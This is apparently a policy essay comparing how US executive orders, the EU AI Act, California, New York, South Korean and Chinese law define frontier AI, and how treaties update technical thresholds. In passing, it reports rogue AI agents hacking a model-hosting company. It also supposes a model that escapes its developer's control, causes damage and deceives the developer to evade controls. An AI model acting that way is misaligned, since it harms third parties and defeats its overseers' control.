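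The statements after the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 are vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements.

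The Chinese formula covers every AI system but leaves "control" undefined. Bessent's covers only military decisions and requires only human involvement, a standard that an officer who approves fifty strikes an hour on a program's advice would certainly meet. The two could apply to quite different things. Trump had also attached a condition to any limits, telling CBS in an interview aired on 8 November that guardrails must not put the country "in a deep second position". *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026), a page that tracks official statements, records the remark.

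### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

In that interview, Trump called the technology "SI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), his executive order of 29 September, directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition of Super Intelligence, which covers the technologies that an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that pursues goals set by humans and can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition includes spam filters and programs that suggest films.

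The US executive order renaming AI “super intelligence” changes the vocabulary of new official documents but not the scope of federal law. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations and contracts stay as they are. A legal definition could change that later. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft one. Congress would still have to enact it.

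Other American politicians use the term differently or refuse it. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that have reached, or nearly reached, superintelligence. Six days before Trump's order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). If Congress passed such a ban, the statute's own definition would determine what it covered, but for a while an American official could be promoting "Super Intelligence" in one document and studying a ban on superintelligence in another.

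Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that they concern frontier AI systems and create no binding rules. The White House had not posted the accord's text on its website as of the evening of 5 October, according to Inside the Suits. The administration has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

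An accord with six named signatories hardly needs to define who must comply, but its auditors have to know which systems to examine. If they took the official term literally, they would examine Google's spam filter as well as its strongest model. Presumably nobody intends that. Companies and officials in a voluntary arrangement can settle the question informally, but two governments that distrust each other would find that harder.

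### One treaty, two meanings

Suppose the United States and several other countries sign an agreement with two clauses. Each party must report every "super intelligence" system to the others, and no party may develop "super intelligence" until scientists agree that it is safe.

Most researchers would give the term "superintelligence" its usual meaning. The best-known short definition is in the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign organisation. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

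| System | Duties under the US official usage | Duties under the October 2025 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's fraud filter | Report it, and develop no more | None |
| A model that outdoes every mathematician but botches routine bookkeeping | Report it, and develop no more | Probably none |
| A system better than any person at nearly all mental work | Report it, and develop no more | Report it, and develop no more |

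Under the US usage, the ban would absurdly cover fraud filters, which no government would give up, so the misunderstanding would probably surface during the negotiations. With a softer duty, it is more likely to go unnoticed. If the parties promised only to keep super intelligence under human control, the United States could regard that as a general principle for all software, while its partners believed they had obtained a specific promise about future machines. Both sides could sign without noticing the difference until it mattered.

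Under the Vienna Convention, a term has a special meaning only if the parties intended one, and an American executive order is weak evidence of what other governments intended. Defining the term in one line would still be safer.

The October 2025 wording would need work before it could serve as that line. "All humans" could mean the best individual at each task or whole organisations working together, which is a much higher bar. The wording would also have to specify how many failures "essentially all" permits. The timing problem of capability tests is most serious here because the ban is on *development* itself. A company training ever stronger models could cross the line while sincerely expecting each one to stay below it, so the ban would need an earlier marker, such as the compute limit Scher and colleagues propose.

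### Defining the developer

Another option is to define the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed this for domestic regulation in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They suggested regulating developers whose yearly spending on AI research and development passes a threshold, with $1 billion as an illustration.

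One argument for regulating AI companies above a spending threshold is that much of the risk comes from how a company operates, including how it protects its models from theft and how it uses them internally before release. Regulators already supervise banks as institutions, without approving each loan. A spending threshold also spares start-ups and universities, and it does not depend on the weakening link between a model's training compute and its abilities.

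In a treaty, this approach would avoid several problems described earlier. Nobody would have to decide whether two versions are the same model, and a company could not escape the treaty by distilling its large model into a small one. The approach also suits dangers that come from a company as a whole, such as Anthropic's accelerating research.

The main objection is that capable models can come from developers with modest budgets. At the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, the computing for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have cost about $4 million. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would multiply that figure, perhaps many times over, but the total could still be far below $1 billion. Rules for developers also do little to control what others do with copies of a downloadable model.

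Rival governments would also have difficulty using spending figures. A state laboratory may get chips and electricity without paying market prices, a conglomerate can book AI work under another heading, and engineers cost less in some countries than in others. Foreign inspectors would have to check accounts instead of chips, which may not be easier. A developer test seems best as one of several ways to come under a treaty, so that a small company with a dangerous model is still covered. Regulators can also combine tests to narrow a rule, as California does by adding a revenue test to its compute threshold for some duties.

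### What this wording can support

Descriptions in words are good enough for political commitments. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but they probably would not have agreed on a compute threshold that week. The drawback is that signatories can rarely be caught breaking such commitments. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms of the White House accord for companies as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

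Information exchange can also work with loose terms, partly because it does not always need a definition of frontier AI. The Paris signatories want to share timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents". Uuk relays a warning from the EU's technology chief about incidents such as the one in which rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A government could report such an incident without establishing whether the model was among the world's best. It would need to know what counts as serious, and the signatories recognise the value of aligning how they classify incidents. Reports about the models themselves depend more on wording, but a party unsure whether to report a model can report it anyway.

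A treaty can use a verbal description to set binding duties, as the Council of Europe's AI convention does. But if an enforceable limit applied to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would be covered, because it does not know what its competitors will release next month. Governments that wanted to enforce such a limit would have to accept an outside body's rulings against their own companies.

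## National laws that define frontier models differently

Legislatures have had to define frontier AI more exactly than the summits did, because companies can be fined for misreading a law. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute in their definitions, but their laws cover different models and impose different duties on developers. China mainly regulates AI services that companies offer to the public.

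### The EU's presumption

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its "systemic risk" category if the model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The basic test is therefore a qualitative comparison with other models, much like the Seoul definition. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets this test.

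Article 52 lets the company rebut the presumption when it notifies the European Commission, by arguing that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the company. The two articles don't quite match, since the presumption is about capability but the company has to argue about risk. The Act treats systemic risk as a product of high-impact capabilities, though, so a model's limited capabilities could still help the company's case. GPT-4, for example, is over the threshold but now far behind the leading models, and the developer of a new model no better than GPT-4 would probably have a good case.

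Developers of models in the category must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most detailed account of how to meet these duties is a code of practice that binds only its signatories.

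The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 left these articles unchanged. With some exceptions, it made the EU's AI Office solely responsible for overseeing systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority can now apply the AI Act to both the model and the product.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). A model above that threshold is covered even if the company can show that it is weak or harmless. The law also covers a developer that has only begun training and intends to use that much compute, so companies know whether they are covered before a model exists.

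Under California's law, the total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer later makes. The law does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic text for that training. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 under the Commission's method, but in California the company could argue that it is 9 × 10^25 and that the law does not apply.

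California also bases developers' duties on revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a model on release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from internal use, normally every three months.

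Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to these larger companies. Smaller developers also have reporting duties but face no such penalty for ignoring them, although their employees can sue if punished for reporting dangers. Revenue is also a poor measure of resources, because a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing counts as small.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies California's definitions almost word for word, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement and share the cost of the office that supervises them. Accredited universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

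According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 defined frontier models by both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The final law dropped that provision, one of the few that any legislature had passed to address distillation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and adopted California's revenue test.

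### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that the draft decree applied safety duties to "high-performance" systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative compute. Operators of these systems may have to manage risks and protect users throughout a system's life.

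It is less certain what the final decree contains on this point. MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* reported that the government promised to finalise it largely as drafted, but Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* notes that the signed version omits some provisions announced earlier. Schwab and colleagues, working from the primary texts, did find a numerical trigger in Korean law, but they also found a power to designate models and a test of how a system is used, so crossing 10^26 may not be enough by itself.

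Separate duties cover "high-impact" AI, a category based on how a system is used, regardless of its training compute. It includes systems that assess schoolchildren. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both sets of rules. The science ministry published guidelines on the safety duties the day the law took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines on AI*. A formal notice on how to carry out those duties was still a draft in August 2026, when BSA, a software industry group, asked the government to postpone it.

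Both the Stimson Center and the IAPP article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* misstate the South Korean threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, instead of 10^26 total operations used in training. Reaching that speed would take roughly 100 billion H100 chips. A treaty should include the full phrase "total operations used in training."

### China and the US federal government

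China's main rules on generative AI contain no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. By March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China had registered 346 generative AI services, many more than the number of models any compute threshold then covered.

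China's measures exempt research and development that does not reach the public. A company could therefore train the world's most powerful model for internal use without triggering them, but would need to register a modest public chatbot. China uses numerical tests for content. In a 2024 technical document, its cybersecurity standards committee asks providers to test a service on at least 2,000 questions and reach a pass rate of 90 percent. The questions mostly test for illegal or politically sensitive answers, discrimination and similar harms. A non-binding framework from September 2025 covers loss of human control and help with weapons, but sets no compute limit for either.

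The US federal government no longer has a compute threshold. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for legislation to override them. The order cannot repeal state laws, but Congress can pre-empt them, and California's SB 53 expressly does not apply if that happens. American negotiators could then no longer cite the California and New York thresholds as existing US practice.

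### The laws side by side

| Law | Number | What counts toward it | Extra conditions | Can the company rebut it? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Nearly all compute that adds to capability | The model must be general-purpose; the Commission can also designate models below the line | Yes, in exceptional cases | Test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
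| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Training and the developer's later modifications | Foundation models only; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Publish basic facts and report incidents; large companies also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California, with an exemption for university research | No | Similar to California, with faster incident reports and a filing duty for large companies |
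| South Korea | At least 10^26 | Cumulative training compute | Designation and use may also matter | Not written as a presumption | Manage risks and protect users |
| China's Interim Measures | None | Nothing | The company offers the service to the public | Not applicable | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence opinion |

Suppose two companies each train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offer it in all five places after January 2027. One company earned $200 million last year and the other earned $5 billion. Later, each trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

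| Place | 3 × 10^25, either company | 2 × 10^26, $200 million in revenue | 2 × 10^26, $5 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties | Full systemic-risk duties |
| California | No frontier duties | Basic duties, no civil penalty | Full duties |
| New York | No frontier duties | Basic duties, no civil penalty for breaching them | Full duties, plus filing and fees |
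| South Korea | No high-performance duties | Probably safety duties | Probably safety duties |
| China | Assessment and filing, if the service could influence opinion | Same | Same |

The first model counts as a frontier model in Europe but not in the United States or Korea. The developer's revenue matters only in the two American states, and only if the model was trained with more than 10^26 operations.

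The possible penalties differ even more. The EU can fine the company with $5 billion in revenue up to about $150 million, or 3 percent of its revenue. It can fine the company with $200 million up to €15 million, which is over 7 percent of its revenue, while California exempts that company from civil penalties altogether.

A cheap but capable model such as Kimi K2.5 would probably fall below all of the compute thresholds. California's legislature foresaw such cases and acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

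### How many jurisdictions have a definition

Most governments define no numerical threshold. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty "middle powers", meaning places that matter for AI regulation but have no developer with a model above California's threshold. The sample excludes the United States and China, and counts the EU, France and Germany as separate jurisdictions. Seventeen of the twenty have at least one definition of general-purpose AI or a close equivalent, such as generative AI.

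Fifteen of those seventeen define it only by a written description, the kind of content it produces, or both. Only the EU and South Korea add a compute threshold and a power to designate models. The EU's threshold also applies in France and Germany, so four of the twenty have one in force.

Only five of the twenty binding legal instruments in the survey define the class of AI, compared with nearly half of the non-binding ones, although definitions would matter most in binding law. Outside the EU, the survey found no binding duty on a model's developer to evaluate it. Several bills, including ones in Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil, would impose strong duties on providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026. The survey built its framework partly from the EU Act, which helps explain the EU's high scores but has little effect on the count of jurisdictions with a numerical threshold.

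Most governments have no threshold to defend, which is encouraging for treaty negotiators. But they also have no regulator that measures training compute, so a treaty would have to help them create one or rely on somebody else's figures.

### Why different lines make a treaty harder

Each threshold reflects a domestic political compromise. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. He objected partly that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened a working group to craft a new policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the threshold but imposed lighter duties. Companies and legislators that accepted 10^26 on those terms might well resist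 a treaty that used it to license or ban models.

The thresholds also affect domestic and foreign companies differently. No Korean developer had reached 10^26 when Schwab and colleagues closed their survey, so Korea's high-performance duties would apply to foreign companies. The EU's lower threshold probably covers at least one model from the French company Mistral. A treaty that adopted the EU's threshold might require Korea to regulate its own companies much sooner, while one that adopted 10^26 could lead European companies to object to still meeting a stricter standard at home.

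These laws often apply where a model is offered, even if its developer is based elsewhere, so companies gain less by relocating. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state. A company can still withhold a model from a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept its multimodal Llama models out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. But this does not reduce dangers that cross borders, such as theft of the model or loss of control over it.

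Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute about whether strict rules in one market change practice elsewhere. One view is that a company can limit its compliance to one market, for example by selling the same model everywhere but giving only Europeans the full documentation. The opposing view is that the measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market costs too much. Each view seems right for some duties. A company can publish a risk assessment in one place only, but protecting a model's files against theft benefits every user of that model.

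### What a treaty can do about it

A treaty can leave national definitions in place and set a floor that every party must meet. A floor of 10^26 would require no change to the threshold in any of the four laws, but according to published figures, only two or three models exceed it. A floor of 10^25 would cover many more models but require changes to the thresholds in three of the four laws.

Each duty also needs its own threshold. If the treaty required a safety framework from every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, California and New York would have to extend that duty to smaller companies. Incident reporting would be easier to include because the EU and both states already require it above 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

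Even then, the parties would need to agree on what counts as an incident. Schwab and colleagues cite research showing that California and the EU use different categories of harm. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control, hacks another company and causes $10 million in damage, but hurts nobody. California's threshold for property damage is generally more than $1 billion, so the developer would probably not have to report the incident there unless the model had also deceived the developer to get around its controls. The developer probably would have to report it in the EU, which counts serious harm to property.

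Recognition is another option, and the two American states already have a version of it. Either state can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. If a developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, doing so counts as complying with the state law, and breaking the federal rule also breaks the state law. New York also requires copies of the reports.

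Countries could let a company report to one regulator and have the other parties accept the result. The United States and the EU already accept many of each other's aircraft safety approvals. This works if the regulators trust one another, so it suits allies better than rivals.

Finally, a treaty can set its own definition. Under the Vienna Convention, a party cannot use its domestic law to excuse a breach, so parties would have to change their laws where necessary. In the United States, Congress could pass a statute that implements the treaty and overrides the thresholds set by individual states. The EU could keep its 10^25 FLOP threshold for its own purposes and apply the treaty's threshold to treaty duties, though this would add some paperwork.

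A treaty between rivals would probably need its own definition, because national laws leave out governments. New York's law applies only to people and nongovernmental organisations. California's excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU Act excludes purely military systems. A treaty that copied any of these laws would miss the government laboratories that a rival might worry about most.

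### Are the laws converging?

The best evidence that definitions are converging is that New York replaced its own tests with California's. Korea's threshold also matches California's and the one in the revoked federal order. SB 53 encourages further convergence by directing the officials who review its definitions to consider international thresholds and, where it suits the law's purposes, to align with federal ones.

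But two American states adopting the same text shows little about the rest of the world. Korea uses the same number without the revenue test and attaches different duties to it. The EU did not move to 10^26 when it amended the Act in 2026. Schwab and colleagues conclude that the twenty jurisdictions they studied agree on which subjects to address, but that their rules differ greatly in legal force. New York's change also weakened its rules by lowering penalties and dropping coverage of distilled models.

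A treaty that includes China would have to reconcile a larger difference than that between the 10^25 and 10^26 compute thresholds. Chinese regulators already require companies to register many public AI services, but the Interim Measures do not require companies to disclose how much compute they used to train models they don't release. California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models, and large developers must report to the state on the risks of using them internally. China and the United States could not just recognise each other's existing national rules for these models, because China has no equivalent requirement and the US federal government leaves the matter to the states.

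## How definitions are kept up to date

The parties to a treaty will have to revise whatever threshold it adopts, because the leading companies use more compute each year and everyone else needs less to reach a given capability. Treaties and laws usually include a revision clause that sets out who can change a definition and how. The EU has had one for AI since 2024, and the parties to some treaties have used theirs for decades.

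### The EU's unused power

The European Union's *AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission would do this by delegated act, which changes details of a law without a full legislative procedure. It consults experts from the member states, adopts the new threshold and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The new threshold takes effect unless one of them objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so no single government can block a change.

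Several governments and experts have asked for a higher threshold for "systemic" AI models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. In a 2025 study for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues argued for raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They thought 10^25 covered too many older models that probably posed no systemic risk.

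Accounts of the Commission's plans for 2026 are mixed. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the priorities. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) describes the same internal document and reports that the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. The Commission would use designation to cover a capable model below the threshold. In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

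When Parliament and the Council amended the Act in July 2026, they did not change the threshold but rewrote the article on delegated acts. Under the European Union's amending regulation, the Commission keeps its power over the threshold until August 2029. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes it, and either can revoke it at any time. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists no new threshold, so the 2023 figure appears to be still in force.

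The procedure is fast enough, since a new threshold could take effect within three to six months of its adoption. But the Act sets no date for a decision, and its reasons for revision conflict. Better algorithms make smaller models more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold, while more efficient hardware lets more developers exceed it, which is a reason to raise it. If the Commission does nothing, it avoids choosing between them, and companies get a number they can plan around.

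### California's yearly advice

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. California gave no official the power to change the numerical threshold in them. The department should aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will cover them.

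An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. That power was removed to address opposition, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the Legislature now has to adopt any update. Ordinary California statutes take effect on the 1 January after they pass, so a recommendation made this winter would normally change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to five-fold a year, they will be about four to five times larger when the definition takes effect than they were in the evidence used to write it.

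It is too early to judge the review by its results. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited public comments until 1 June 2026, and in August the State of California's register, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no report filed.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical it already covers without ratifying anything:

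1. Expert panels assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years.
2. A party proposes an adjustment, and the secretariat circulates it at least six months before the annual meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
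4. The change binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after the official notice.

A government that cannot accept an adjustment has to leave the protocol, which takes a year's notice.

A meeting in London in June 1990 shows how much time this saves. The original protocol would only have halved the use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The parties adjusted this to a complete phase-out by 2000 for industrialised countries, and the change bound all the parties by March 1991. They also agreed to add new chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride, but this required an ordinary amendment, which took effect in August 1992 and bound only the countries that ratified it.

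The parties have adjusted the protocol several more times, always by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have helped, because a government that held out could be outvoted. But industry was also finding substitutes, and richer countries paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch. Nearly all the parties wanted the chemicals gone eventually and were mostly arguing about dates. An AI threshold is harder to adjust because the parties might disagree about whether it should rise or fall.

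### The chemical schedules after Salisbury

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure, which takes about a year, for making technical changes to its schedules of chemicals. Any party can propose a change. The head of the organisation that runs the convention has 60 days to assess its consequences, and the 41-member Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it is approved. It binds all parties 180 days after the official notice of approval.

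If anyone objects to a change, the parties' annual conference decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote. A single objection therefore delays a change but cannot block it.

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its schedules in 2019, 22 years after it took effect. In March 2018, attackers had used a Novichok nerve agent to poison a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The convention's test of purpose already made this use illegal, but Novichoks were on no schedule, even though a Russian chemist had revealed their existence in 1992. In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks, and Russia later proposed its own list.

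After an objection, the matter went to the conference, which adopted additions from both proposals by consensus in November 2019. They took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Most of the delay came before 2018, when no government had proposed a change. The EU has similarly failed to use a workable procedure for updating its threshold. Under the Montreal Protocol, assessments required the parties to consider whether to make changes every few years, even when there had been no scandal.

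### Tacit acceptance at sea

Shipping treaties once required two-thirds of their parties to accept each amendment explicitly. Governments were slow to send in the paperwork, and the amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea that were adopted between 1966 and 1973 never took effect. MARPOL, the 1973 convention on pollution from ships, therefore treats a government's silence as acceptance.

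Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to MARPOL's technical annexes. Parties then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the objection period ends for every party that has not opted out.

After the tanker *Prestige* broke up off Spain in November 2002, governments voted in December 2003 to retire single-hull tankers sooner. The change took effect in April 2005, 16 months after the vote, the earliest date the rules allow. A country gains little by opting out of such a rule, because other countries can enforce it in their ports.

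Tacit acceptance only helps once governments have voted for a change. In October 2025 they were due to decide on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened the plan's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and governments voted 57 to 49 to put off the decision for a year.

### Speed, opt-outs and the consensus rule

| Mechanism | Who decides | Time to take effect after adoption | Can a state opt out? | Effect of one state's objection |
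|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | 3 to 6 months | No | None by itself |
| California review | The Legislature, on a department's advice | Usually the next 1 January | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Montreal adjustment | Two-thirds of parties voting, with majorities in both groups | Normally 6 months after notice | Only by leaving | None if the others have the votes |
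| Chemical schedules | All parties by silence, otherwise two-thirds at the conference | 180 days after notice | Only by leaving | Moves the decision to the conference |
| MARPOL annexes | Two-thirds of parties voting | At least 16 months | Yes | Exempts only that state |

None of the three treaties lets a single government permanently block a technical change, but the consensus rule used in the autonomous weapons talks would. An outdated threshold would then stay in force as long as any government wanted to keep it. For example, if a threshold had become too high to contain a dangerous capability, a government whose developers worked just below it could refuse every reduction without having to defend the old number on its merits.

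Negotiators who have to decide by consensus can still choose what happens when they don't reach it. They could write a rule that changes the threshold automatically and require consensus to depart from the rule. A government that wanted to keep the old threshold would then need everyone else's agreement. But one government could also keep a bad rule in place by withholding its agreement.

### A technical body or a formula

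Erben and colleagues compare several ways to update the EU threshold. They tentatively prefer continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, because it can respond to a breakthrough between scheduled reviews and build up knowledge that a committee that met only occasionally would lack. They concede that such a body needs a large staff and that its decisions may surprise developers. Scheduled reviews are more predictable, but companies might time training runs around them. Since a large run takes two to six months, the researchers suggest that regulators publish their expected range for the next threshold.

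A body that set thresholds for rival powers would lack the EU's shared courts and trust, and its members might vote as their governments instructed. A formula looks more attractive because nobody has to exercise judgement once the treaty is in force.

One formula the study considers sets the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Epoch AI puts that run, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest runs grow fivefold a year and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the formula produces these figures:

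| Years from now | Largest known run | Threshold | Compute needed today for the same capability as a model at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1.25 × 10^29 |

The threshold keeps its position relative to the leading models, as intended. After two years, however, it would exempt models with capabilities that would take 250 times Grok 4's compute to achieve today. Erben and colleagues recognise that the formula may miss such gains. They want the threshold to cover the top 10 to 20 models, and would lower it in response to spreading capabilities only as a last resort.

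The formula can also fail to identify the leaders, because it depends on what companies disclose. If secret runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the largest is now around 5 × 10^27, and the threshold should be ten times higher than the formula sets it. The threshold could also end up too high. If one company announced a run of 10^28, truthfully or not, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and no longer cover any other model with a published compute figure, including Grok 4. Even without deception, Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 could be wrong by a factor of 30 either way, which would put the threshold anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^27.

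A formula tied to efficiency would lower the threshold as training methods improve:

T = T₀ / r^t

T₀ is the starting threshold, t is the number of years and, as before, r is the factor by which compute needs fall each year. Suppose a treaty starts at 10^25 and assumes r = 3, but the true figure is 10. After three years the threshold is 10^25 / 27, or about 3.7 × 10^23, which is 37 times higher than the correct value of 10^22. If the treaty instead assumes r = 10 and the true figure is 2, the threshold after three years is 10^22 when it should be 1.25 × 10^24, so it is 125 times too low and covers many harmless projects.

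The remedy would be to measure r regularly instead of fixing it in the text. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators fund their own experiments, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time to see how much it contributed, but warn that experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive. Estimates of r currently run from 2 to 50, so whoever chose the figure would in effect be choosing the threshold, and that political decision would be less visible.

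A formula might still serve as a starting point for a technical body. The treaty could apply the calculated number by default, limit how much it can change at each review, and let the body override it if the body publishes its reasons. The treaty should also fix the threshold for each model on the day training starts, so that later changes do not affect models already in training.

### Expiry dates and tests that start a review

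An expiry date forces parties to return to a definition they might otherwise neglect. The most important design choice is what happens if they cannot agree on a replacement. New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension and ended in February 2026 with no successor treaty, so its limits lapsed. If an AI threshold lapsed in the same way, governments that disliked the treaty would only have to wait for the expiry date. A stricter threshold that applied by default after that date would give them a reason to negotiate, though it might discourage them from joining.

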